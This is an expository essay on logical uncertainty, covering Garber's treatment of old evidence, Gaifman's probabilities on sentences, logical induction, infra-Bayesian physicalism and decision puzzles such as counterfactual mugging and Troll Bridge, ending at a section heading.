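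Garber's explanation is that Einstein already knew *e* in 1915 and learned that *h* entails *e*. A logically omniscient scientist would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory, and his first estimate of how likely the theory was would have reflected it. Garber adds that old evidence should not raise the probability of a theory that someone built specifically to fit it, since the builder knew about the entailment from the start.

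An agent can learn "*h* entails *e*" only if it starts out uncertain about it, but the sentence is a logical truth if it is true. Garber allows this uncertainty by giving up what he calls global Bayesianism, in which a scientific robot assigns probabilities to every sentence in an ideal language of science. He compares his own version to a hand-held calculator. A scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, and the calculator treats each as a single unit with no internal structure. The units include *h*, *e* and "*h* entails *e*", and the possible states are all the ways to label the units as true or false. Halpern and Pucella similarly choose worlds for Alice, who leaves out the details of multiplication.

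If the units had no connection at all, "*h* entails *e*" would just be a name. Garber therefore requires the agent to respect one rule of inference:

P(*h* and *e* and "*h* entails *e*") = P(*h* and "*h* entails *e*")

The agent gives no weight to any assignment in which *h* is true, *h* entails *e*, and *e* is false. He proves that an agent who follows this rule can still be uncertain about nearly all entailments.

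He also gives a numerical example. The agent is certain of *e*, so only four assignments have any weight.

| *h* | "*h* entails *e*" | Before the calculation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| False | True | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| True | False | 0.1 | 0 |
| False | False | 0.5 | 0 |

The credence in *h* is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 at first. When the agent finds that *h* entails *e*, it removes the last two assignments, and the credence in *h* becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This is ordinary conditioning, the same operation an agent performs after looking at a coin. Garber considers this an advantage, because he finds it absurd to hold people to a stricter standard in mathematics than elsewhere. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

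Whether the discovery raises the credence in *h* depends on the weights. If the four weights had been 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 from top to bottom, the credence would again have started at 0.4 and the agent would have obeyed the same rule, but the discovery would have lowered the credence to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Garber has shown that a Bayesian can learn from old evidence, but he has not shown that Einstein had to. He admits that somebody would still need to check whether the scientists in the famous cases were uncertain about the entailment. Einstein probably was, because in 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had done the same calculation with an earlier version of the theory and got 18 seconds of arc, far too little.

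Glymour knew of this solution before he published his objection, and he partly agreed with it. He accepted that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but he thought the interesting question was which connections make evidence relevant, and that changes in degrees of belief were a side effect. That may be a fair criticism of the calculator as a theory of scientific evidence. It matters less if the question is how a calculation can change an agent's credences, since the table shows how.

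### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

In all of these examples, the agent never has to put back an assignment it has removed, but mathematicians sometimes do. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a gap in 1890. One step of Kempe's method recoloured two chains of regions at once, and Heawood gave a map where the two recolourings interfere with each other. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the statement in 1976 with the help of a computer, so Kempe's readers had removed the right assignment, but on the basis of a faulty proof.

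An agent that has read a proof should therefore also consider whether the proof is valid. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 to the proof being valid, and would give the statement a probability of 0.6 if the proof were invalid. The proof can be valid or invalid and the statement can be true or false, so there are four combinations.

| The proof is valid | The statement is true | Weight |
|---|---|---|
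| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 |
| No | No | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 |

The credence in the statement is 0.95 + 0.03 = 0.98. Reading the proof has removed only one combination for certain, a valid proof with a false conclusion. If somebody later finds a gap, the agent removes the first row instead, and the credence falls to 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. If somebody finds an equally reliable second proof that has nothing in common with the first, the chance that both are invalid is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the statement still has a 0.6 chance of being true in that case, the credence rises to 0.9975 + 0.0015 = 0.999.

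The 0.95 should depend on the conclusion as well as the steps. A valid proof from true axioms cannot have a false conclusion, so nobody should be more confident in a proof than in its conclusion. A reader who finds no mistake in a page of algebra ending in 1 = 2 should still conclude that the page contains a mistake. The 0.95 should also depend on the proof's length. If each step has one chance in ten thousand of containing a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a proof of a thousand steps has only about a 0.90 probability of containing none. Computer checking can reduce the risk, as when Georges Gonthier used a program to verify every step of a proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, but people still have to trust the program and the machine it runs on.

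Alice would have been better off treating her own division in this way. When she got a remainder, she removed every case in which 73 divides a googol plus one. Bayes' rule can never raise a weight of 0, so her friend's result could not change her mind. She could instead have allowed a 5% chance of a slip in any long division and assumed that a slip leaves a random remainder. Her credence that 73 divides the number would then start at 1/73, and her remainder would lower it to less than one in a thousand. When her friend divided and got no remainder, Alice's credence would rise to about 49%, because a slip would produce that result only about once in 73 times, which makes it much stronger evidence than hers. If a third person divided independently and also got no remainder, it would rise above 99.9%.

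## What probability to give an unproved statement

Alice's credence that 73 divides a googol plus one started at 1/73, because one in every 73 whole numbers is divisible by 73. She guessed that her chance of a slip was 5%. She used Bayes' rule to update these numbers, but the rule doesn't determine their starting values. Logicians have looked for a theory that gives a credence to every sentence Alice can write down, including those that nobody has proved or refuted.

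### A measure over structures

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed to spread probability over structures, much as Kripke's pupils spread it over the 36 states of two dice. A *measure* μ gives sets of structures weights that add up to 1 in total. The probability of a sentence is the weight of all the structures where it is true:

P(φ) = μ{S : φ holds in S}

Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.6 on the ordinary flat plane and 0.4 on the hyperbolic plane. Its credence in the parallel postulate is then 0.6. Its credence in Euclid's other axioms is 1, because they are true in both planes.

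This works well for the parallel postulate, which is independent of the other axioms. It fails for unproved theorems, for the same reason as with possible worlds. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic puts all its weight on structures where they are true. Every theorem φ is true in all of those structures, so P(φ) = 1. The agent's credence that the googolth digit of π is odd must again be 1 or 0.

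Gaifman also studied a stricter condition, which requires every object in a structure to have a name, such as 0, 1, 2 and so on. "Every number has property F" is then true exactly when each named number has F, so its probability is a limit:

P(every number has F) = lim P(0 has F, and 1 has F, …, and *n* has F) as *n* → ∞

The condition is attractive because it lets an agent learn general laws from examples. If the agent starts with some credence in a law and keeps finding that the law holds, its credence approaches 1. Marcus Hutter and his co-authors wanted a prior that learns this way and meets several other requirements, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that such priors exist.

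In arithmetic, however, an agent that meets this condition is already certain of every true statement. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a short calculation proves it for 4, another for 6, and so on. Each of these theorems has probability 1, so the limit is also 1, and the agent is certain of the conjecture even if no proof of it exists. No program could imitate this agent. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that Hutter's prior has no computable approximation, so a program cannot even produce guesses that eventually settle on the right probabilities.

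### Only the sentences an agent can handle

Forty years later, Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, restricted the probabilities to a limited stock of sentences that the agent can handle. The agent has to respect only the logical connections it can recognise among them. If the stock contains "the googolth digit is odd" and "the googolth digit is even" but not the lines of the calculation, the agent can give each of the two statements a credence of 1/2 without breaking any rule. Garber's calculator works in a similar way.

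A small set of sentences is enough to describe how people use randomised tests for prime numbers, such as the one Michael Rabin published in 1980. In each round of Rabin's test, a computer picks a random number and does a short calculation with it. A prime always passes, and a number that is not prime passes at most a quarter of the time. For a number about the size of a googol that is not divisible by 2 or 3, the agent's credence that it is prime starts at about 1/77.

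1. Out of 77 such numbers, about one is prime, and it passes every round.
2. The other 76 each have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing five rounds, so on average at most 0.074 of them pass.
3. If the number passes five rounds, the credence that it is prime rises to at least 1/1.074, or 93%.
4. If it passes ten rounds, the credence rises above 99.99%.

An agent can change the probability it gives to a number being prime before anyone has proved anything about the number. A measure over structures cannot describe this change, because the number is either prime in all the structures or prime in none.

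The mathematician Doron Zeilberger expected his colleagues to accept more and more results of this kind, which he called semi-rigorous. In 1993 he imagined an abstract from around 2100 that gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 0.99999 and adds that certainty would cost ten billion dollars. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and concludes that semi-rigorous proofs would be partly subjective. In the example of the prime, the subjective part is the starting credence of 1/77. It hardly matters after ten rounds, because someone who starts at 1/29 will also end above 99.99%. But the starting credence matters a great deal for Goldbach's conjecture, because nobody has a test like Rabin's for it.

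If an agent has credences for only a limited set of sentences, it is also unclear how it should assign credences to new ones. For example, if it adds a line of the calculation of π, its old credences do not determine a credence for that line.

### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives credences to all sentences and judges them by how they change over time. On each day *n*, the agent has a finite list, D*ₙ*, of the theorems proved so far, which keeps every earlier theorem. For example, mathematicians might send computer-checked proofs to a public database.

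Each day, the agent also sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and this price is its credence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 0.5, anyone can buy a share from the agent or sell one to it for 50 cents (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices, and it may use the whole history of prices, including today's. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can work out its strategy for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or 5*n*³.

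Bettors can settle a bet on the coin under the cup when somebody lifts the cup, but bets on mathematics may stay open for centuries, and bets on independent statements never close. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings using truth assignments. They consider every assignment in which all the theorems in D*ₙ* are true and "not", "and", "or" and "if" work in the usual way, even if it gets arithmetic wrong in ways that nobody has discovered. The trader's net worth under each of these assignments is a *plausible* value of its holdings on day *n*.

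A trader exploits the agent if the trader's plausible net worth, over all days and all the assignments left on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent. An agent that meets this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, in the spirit of Hacking's proposal. A bookmaker who has secretly computed the googolth digit of pi can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no fast program can increase its winnings without limit while risking only a limited amount.

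### A trade between two sentences

Let φ again be "73 divides a googol plus one" and ψ be "a googol plus one is not prime". Suppose the agent's price is 0.70 for φ and 0.50 for ψ. A trader sells the agent one share of φ and buys one share of ψ from it, which leaves the trader with 20 cents in cash. The final value of the trade depends on the truth assignment.

| φ | ψ | Cash | Owed on φ | Received on ψ | Total |
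|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.20 | −1 | +1 | 0.20 |
| True | False | 0.20 | −1 | 0 | −0.80 |
| False | True | 0.20 | 0 | +1 | 1.20 |
| False | False | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Before anyone has proved "if φ, then ψ", all four assignments are possible, and the trader loses 80 cents in one of them. The prices are reasonable at this stage. For example, weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 on the four rows give 0.70 for φ and 0.50 for ψ.

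A proof of "if φ, then ψ" removes the second row, and the trader then gains at least 20 cents in every remaining row. Because ψ is true in every remaining row where φ is true, no weights on those three rows could produce the agent's prices. If the agent kept its prices, the trader could repeat the trade every day and gain without limit. So the agent has to lower the price of φ or raise the price of ψ until φ costs no more than ψ.

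The trader does not have to wait for the proof. If it makes the trade every day from the start and the proof arrives on day 1,000, its worst plausible loss is about $800, reached just before the proof. After that, all its trades are safe and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the agent too. If no proof ever arrives, its possible loss keeps growing, so it does not count as exploiting the agent.

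Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B on its own. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten shares of B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10.

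### Finding the prices

Such an agent could be impossible to build, because the prices depend on the traders, who react to the prices. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents could profit at any price the agent chose.

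Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the agent can choose that price.

Their algorithm uses this to build a logical inductor in four steps:

1. It lists programs together with time limits, so that every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list.
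2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could exceed the budget under some remaining truth assignment.
3. It combines the traders into one large trader. The *k*th trader on the list, with a budget of *b* dollars, gets a weight of 2 to the power −(*k* + *b*), so the combined losses stay limited.
4. Each day, it looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most a tiny amount.

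The large trader contains a small copy of every trader on the list, so if any of them could exploit the agent, the large trader could too. The prices prevent the large trader from exploiting the agent, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

### What follows from the criterion

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence φ, the price P*ₙ*(φ), approaches a limit as *n* grows. The agent that only removed truth assignments could have a credence that alternated between 1/3 and 1/2 forever. A trader could then repeatedly buy a share at 1/3 and sell it at 1/2, gaining 1/6 each time and never risking more than 1/3.

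The limiting probability is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every independent sentence. It cannot be 0 for an independent sentence because a trader with one dollar could exploit that. The trader spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when the price drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price approached 0, the trader would keep accumulating shares. Some truth assignment always remains in which each share is worth $1, so the trader's plausible gains would grow without bound.

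Together, the limits obey all the rules of probability and form a measure of Gaifman's original kind, but they do not meet his stricter condition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof, a logical inductor's credence in it stays below some fixed number less than 1, even after the agent has checked every even number up to a googol. This caution is reasonable because no proof from the axioms will ever rule out the structures in which an independent conjecture has an exception.

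An agent could end up certain of every theorem, and of nothing else, by giving each sentence a credence of 0 until it found a proof. Logical inductors do better, because they anticipate provable patterns. Suppose a program can efficiently write down sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of which are theorems. Then

P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) → 1 as *n* → ∞

even if the proof of φ*ₙ* reaches the list long after day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. The only way to prove it for the input *n* is to run the program on *n*, which may take a million years. A logical inductor nevertheless comes to expect 0, 1 or 2 for each new input well before the run finishes. If it did not, a trader could buy these sentences whenever they cost less than 99 cents, wait for the proofs, and gain at least a cent each time. The paper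 compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related before they can determine which ones are true. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the credences a logical inductor gives to the seven eventually add up to about 3.

### The digits of π

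The theorem about digits concerns sequences of sentences that look random to the traders. Suppose the axioms prove or disprove every sentence in the sequence, and a fraction *p* of the sentences are true, both in the whole sequence and in any infinite subsequence that an efficient method can select, even a method that uses the agent's own prices. Then P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) approaches *p*.

This doesn't apply directly to "the *n*th digit of π is odd", because computing the *n*th digit takes only a polynomial number of steps. By day *n* some traders can already compute it, so the agent has to learn it as well. The digits need to be harder to compute. One could take the 10th digit, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on, where the known methods take at least about ten times as long for each new digit. If half of these are odd, and no efficient method can find a selection where the fraction is different, the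 agent's credence that the next one is odd approaches 1/2. The googolth digit is the hundredth in this sequence. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, though no pattern in them has been found.

This deals with part of the reference class problem. The agent does not have to choose one collection of similar cases, because traders can bet on any collection that a fast program can pick out. If the agent's average credence in the sentences of such a collection settled on a number other than the fraction that are true, a trader would profit from the difference. For instance, a trader that used the algebra of *x* + 1 would make money from an agent that considered only the size of numbers like a googol plus one.

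However, the guarantee applies only to infinite collections, and it is weaker when the fraction of true sentences never settles. Suppose one sentence depends on whether some distant digit is odd or even, the next ten all depend on another digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A credence of 1/2 is right for every sentence whose digit nobody can predict. But if the digit for a block of a billion sentences makes them all true, then about nine tenths or more of all the sentences so far are true, and the agent will seem to have been badly wrong.

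### How long it takes

A logical inductor need not have a sensible credence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it remains a logical inductor even if you ruin its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to 0 on the 23rd day. An agent could therefore be 99% sure for the next thousand years, for no reason, that the googolth digit is odd and still meet the criterion.

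It is natural to ask for a deadline by which the credences must be good. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can compute one, not only for their own algorithm but for any logical inductor that a program can run. Suppose a program could tell you, for any theorem, a day after which its price stays above 0.9, another after which it stays above 0.99, and so on. You could then find out whether any sentence φ has a proof by running two searches at once:

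1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a broken deadline, such as a price of 0.98 after the day from which the price of a theorem would have to stay above 0.99.

If φ has a proof, the first search finds it, and φ's price meets every deadline. If φ has no proof, its price approaches a limit below 1 and eventually misses a deadline, which the second search finds. Running both searches would therefore decide for every sentence whether it has a proof, but Church and Turing showed that no method can do this.

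The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical", though they give no figure for its running time because that depends on the order in which it goes through traders and possible prices. One reason it is slow is that, to keep the traders within their budgets, it considers every combination of truth values for the sentences they hold. With 300 unrelated sentences, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

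A commenter on MIRI's post about embedded world-models argued that theories like this cannot guide a real agent. The algorithm competes with every fast strategy but may not be fast itself, so a real agent has to run one of the strategies it compares. The commenter compared this to saying that a chess player approximates the rule "consult all possible chess players and trust those who have won most". A good player may make the moves this rule would give but is not following it.

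Another reader replied that searching all chess games is equally impractical, yet a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is ahead plays rather well. The commenter answered that many methods lead to the same ideal if you run them forever, and that the ideal does not explain why one of them works well when you stop early. For example, the infinite series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 and so on converges to π but needs hundreds of terms before it stays at 3.14, whereas a series for π that John Machin found in 1706 needs only three.

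The commenter is right about anyone who needs a credence today. Logical induction is valuable because it shows which requirements on credences are compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements from earlier work. They designed their algorithm to meet only two (that a program can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice) and proved that ten others follow. They also acknowledge that it does not meet Savage's requirement. The algorithm does not assess whether a computation is worth its cost, so it would not help the person deciding whether to pay $4 to learn a digit of π.

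### Uncertainty about what programs output

Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* treats uncertainty about mathematics as uncertainty about what programs output. The agent has beliefs about pairs, each combining a way the physical universe could be with a *computational world*, a list that gives an output for every program. In some lists, the program that computes the googolth digit of π outputs the wrong digit, and in others a program that adds 1 and 1 outputs 3.

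Taylor objected that in a world where 1 + 1 = 3, the conclusions depend on the order in which you draw them. A computational world avoids this because it contains a separate entry for every program, and nobody has to derive one entry from another. But the entries may contradict each other. For example, the list might have "odd" both for a program that prints the parity of the googolth digit and for one that prints the opposite parity. The agent has to notice such contradictions and give lists that contain them little or no weight.

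Beliefs about pairs let physical evidence bear on mathematical questions. Suppose an astronomer has a new law of gravity and a program that works out whether the Earth would stay in orbit under that law. The program has not finished running. The astronomer gives credence 1/2 to the law and, independently, 1/2 to the output "stays". If the law is false, some other law keeps the Earth in orbit.

| The law is true | The program's output | Before looking | Given that the Earth stays in orbit |
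|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Stays" | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | "Leaves" | 1/4 | 0 |
| No | "Stays" | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | "Leaves" | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The Earth is still in orbit, which rules out the second row. The credence in the law falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the credence that the program will output "stays" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has done any more of the calculation.

The table uses ordinary probabilities, whereas Kosoy's theory uses sets of weightings, as her other work does for incomplete hypotheses. The weights in each weighting need not add up to 1. The theory also determines which computational worlds are compatible with each state of the physical universe. If no computer has ever calculated the googolth digit, the physical facts may be compatible with both "odd" and "even". If a reliable computer has printed "odd", only the computational worlds with "odd" are compatible with what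 is on the screen. The theory can therefore represent which computations the universe has, in effect, carried out.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the connection between mathematics and physics more explicitly than logical induction does. But allowing both lists with "odd" and lists with "even" does not determine how much weight the agent should give to each, so the probability of one half still has to come from the agent's starting beliefs.

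### Worlds, structures or sentences

These theories assign their probabilities to different things.

| Theory | What has a probability | Can an unproved theorem have a credence below 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaifman's measures (1964) | Sets of structures | No |
| Gaifman's restricted version (2004) | A limited stock of sentences | Yes |
| Logical induction | Sentences | Yes, but the credence approaches 1 |
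| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Pairs of a physical universe and a list of program outputs | Yes |

Only infra-Bayesian physicalism has anything like a world in which the digit is wrong, and that world is just a list of outputs, some of them false. Each list is complete, so no agent could write one out, but an agent can describe a class of them by fixing the few outputs it cares about.

Logical induction uses truth assignments but does not need weights on them. After "if φ, then ψ" is proved, no weighting of the remaining assignments gives φ a price of 0.70 and ψ a price of 0.50, yet a logical inductor may keep those prices for a while. The assignments are used only to value a trader's holdings, which can be done without them. A sentence is true in every assignment left on day *n* exactly when it follows from the theorems in D*ₙ* by the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if". So instead of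 checking that the trader gains at least 20 cents in all three remaining rows, one can derive the same minimum from "if φ, then ψ".

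## Choosing when an option may be logically impossible

An agent can bet on an unproved statement once it has a credence in it. Choosing is harder when the unproved statement is about the agent's own choice. Suppose a robot comes to a fork in a path. It knows its own program, which is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same output). For its current inputs, the output is "left". Given the program and the inputs, "the robot goes right" is as impossible as a false statement about a digit of π. But to choose sensibly, the robot has to compare going left with going right. If all worlds are coherent, the program goes right in none of them, so the robot has nothing to compare going left with.

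### Listing worlds for two twins

Shminux's method is to list the possible worlds, write down how good each one is, and see which kind of agent does best. *Decisions are not about changing the world* applies this to twins who reason identically. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. One twin's winnings are as follows.

| | The other twin cooperates | The other twin defects |
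|---|---|---|
| This twin cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| This twin defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory of choice, evaluates an act only by what it causes. Neither twin can affect what happens in the other room, so the theory treats the other twin's probability *p* of cooperating as fixed. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the theory recommends defecting.

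Shminux crosses out the two cells of the payoff table where the twins choose differently, because the twins reason the same way. Two worlds remain, one where both cooperate, worth $1,000,000, and one where both defect, worth $1,000.

However, if the twins are deterministic, one of the two remaining worlds is also impossible. If both are going to defect, a world where the same programs get the same inputs and both cooperate is no more coherent than a world where only one does. The reason to keep it must be that a twin can work out that their choices will match before working out what the choices will be. "Possible" in shminux's list therefore must mean "not yet ruled out", which fits the view that worlds are part of an observer's mental model.

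The method also needs more than a list of possible outcomes when the opponent doesn't always match the agent. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, so all four outcomes are possible. With the twins' winnings, cooperating is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and defecting is worth 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000. These calculations use one probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent cooperates, and another if the agent defects. The problem supplies both probabilities here, but an agent would usually have to find out for itself how often another's choice matches its own.

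### Paying because a digit is even

In counterfactual mugging, Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a coin and asks you for $100 because it landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of π after the decimal point. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you were someone who would pay if it was even.

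| | The digit is odd | The digit is even | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| You would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before anyone knows the digit, being someone who pays is worth $4,950. Once you know it is 8, paying loses $100. People who would pay after the coin toss may want to refuse here, because the coin could have landed the other way but the digit could not have been different. Nesov devised the puzzle to show that this reasoning is mistaken.

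An argument for paying is that you might have to decide in advance. Suppose you can't compute the digit today, but you have to write a program that will meet Omega tomorrow with plenty of computing power, and its winnings and losses will be yours. Choosing whether the program pays amounts to accepting or refusing a bet worth $4,950, so you would write one that pays. It then seems inconsistent to refuse when you are in the program's place.

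The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* concludes from this argument that an agent that always does what its earlier self would have wanted must keep its original weights on mathematical statements forever. This conclusion is uncomfortable because the agent would keep accepting losses for the sake of cases where 2 + 2 = 5, long after learning that 2 + 2 = 4.

In the coin case, a modal realist can say that the payment helps your counterpart in another universe, where the coin landed heads and they are $10,000 richer, but there is no universe where the 10,000th digit of π is odd. A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* makes a similar point, that ignoring what you have learned about the physical world fits well with modal realism, but that it is unclear what view of reality would support ignoring what you have learned about mathematics. Someone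 who interprets probabilities as degrees of caring could reply that they simply care about the impossible cases too. A reader of the post on logical probabilities objected that an agent should care about what a statement describes rather than the statement itself. On that view, the impossible cases contain nothing to care about, because a false statement about π describes nothing.

The same reader gave another argument for refusing. Calculating a digit teaches you something about the whole collection of possible worlds, whereas seeing how a coin landed only teaches you where you are within it. Your earlier plan was the best one for a collection that you now know you had wrong, which gives you a reason to revise it that you wouldn't have after a coin toss. The reader leaned towards not paying, but was unsure how to weigh the earlier point of view against the later one.

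Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a case in which you want only paperclips, and Omega has given you control of a universe because the millionth digit of π is odd. You can use this universe to make 10¹⁰ paperclips, or someone else could use it to make 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given an agent that wants only staples control of a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks you to hand over control, since you would both have agreed to such a swap before knowing the digit. At even odds, the swap would have raised your expected number of paperclips from half of 10¹⁰ to half of 10²⁰. But you have checked that the digit is odd, so handing over control now would mean no paperclips.

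One reader would hand over control for a reason that doesn't rely on false mathematics. If there are many universes, such offers presumably occur in a large number of them, with the roles reversed in about half. If all the agents accepted, they would get more of what they want. This is a good reason if those universes exist, but it doesn't address the puzzle, which is how a case that exists nowhere should affect your choice.

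### What would Omega predict?

The puzzle may not have a definite answer. Nesov looks at it from Omega's side, using the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Suppose you plan to calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If Omega predicts you by running a copy of your program, the copy finds that the digit is odd and pays, so you get $10,000. If the digit had been even, you would have refused to pay and lost nothing, so this plan can never lose money.

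Nesov rules it out by specifying how Omega makes its prediction. Omega edits the copy, replacing the step that reports whether the digit is odd with the answer "no". The edited copy refuses to pay, so you get nothing. The edited copy contains no contradiction and is a working program that differs slightly from yours.

A commenter asked what Omega would edit if the question were about the number 0 instead of a distant digit, and concluded that the prediction depends on arbitrary details of how Omega works. Nesov thought the two cases differ in degree. Knowledge of a distant digit enters your thinking at one place, but the fact that 0 is even affects so much else that the edit would be very hard to make. That answers the question about 0, but the prediction still depends on arbitrary details, because two predictors could make different edits for the same digit.

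The commenter also noted that a related question, what you would do if somebody *told* you that the digit is even, does have a definite answer. Omega can run your program with that message as input, whether or not the message is true. Nothing impossible happens in this version, although an agent that checks the message may discover that it is false.

Another complaint was that Omega could look up digits beforehand and only approach people when it can collect. Nesov stipulates that Omega doesn't do this. A reader of the later post suggested a fairer procedure, in which Omega tosses a coin to decide whether "odd" or "even" means you pay. The coin then determines who pays, and the other outcome is an ordinary possible world. This makes paying much easier to defend, but only because it turns the puzzle back into the original one.

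### When everything follows

A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is a *counterpossible*. Lewis evaluates "if A had happened, B would have" by considering only worlds where A happens. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is, as *Williamson on Counterpossibles* explains. McCloone, Grützner and Stuart (2022), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, call this the vacuity thesis and describe it as a common view.

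The vacuity thesis can't help the robot at the fork choose, because it makes "if I went right, I would find gold" and "if I went right, I would fall off a cliff" both true when the robot's program goes left. People also seem to make finer distinctions. Soares and Fallenstein mention the claim that codes used on the Internet would fail if P were equal to NP, which would mean, roughly, that any puzzle whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even after a proof that P and NP differ, this claim would still seem right, and "if P were equal to NP, the codes would be safe" would still seem wrong.

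Ordinary logic has the same defect as Lewis's account. The rule that anything follows from a contradiction, called the *principle of explosion*, made a bet on a false mathematical statement look worth half a billion dollars. The derivation is short. Suppose someone offers you a bet that the 10,000th digit of π is odd.

1. The digit is even, by calculation.
2. Suppose that it is odd, and so not even.
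3. From line 1, either the digit is even or the bet will win you a billion dollars.
4. By line 2 the digit is not even, so the bet will win you a billion dollars.

Each step is valid. But the same steps also show that the bet will lose you a billion, so an agent that reasons this way gets no guidance.

The *five-and-ten problem* is subtler, because the agent never believes anything false. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs about what it will get in each case and acts on the first pair of conditionals it proves. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

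1. Suppose S has a proof and the agent finds it first. Since $5 is better than nothing, the agent takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true by default.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows its own program.
4. A theorem of Martin Löb's from 1955 implies that if the axioms of arithmetic prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S.
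5. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent may avoid acting on the bad proof if it first finds a proof that taking the $10 gets it $10, so the order of the search matters. The bad proof is still valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it.

*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* has a comment that attributes the problem to using the "if" of logic where choice needs a different "if". English marks a similar difference. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is certainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is doubtful. An agent making a choice needs conditionals of the second kind, which a search for proofs does not supply.

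A well-known patch is to have the agent do the opposite whenever it proves what it will do. If its axioms are sound, it can never find such a proof, since finding one would make the proof's conclusion false. The Troll Bridge puzzle defeats this patch. In the puzzle, a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses only because of this rule. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Then only the rule could make it cross, so the troll would blow up the bridge if it did. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. The agent therefore does not cross, although it could have crossed safely for an ordinary reason.

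### The order of the steps

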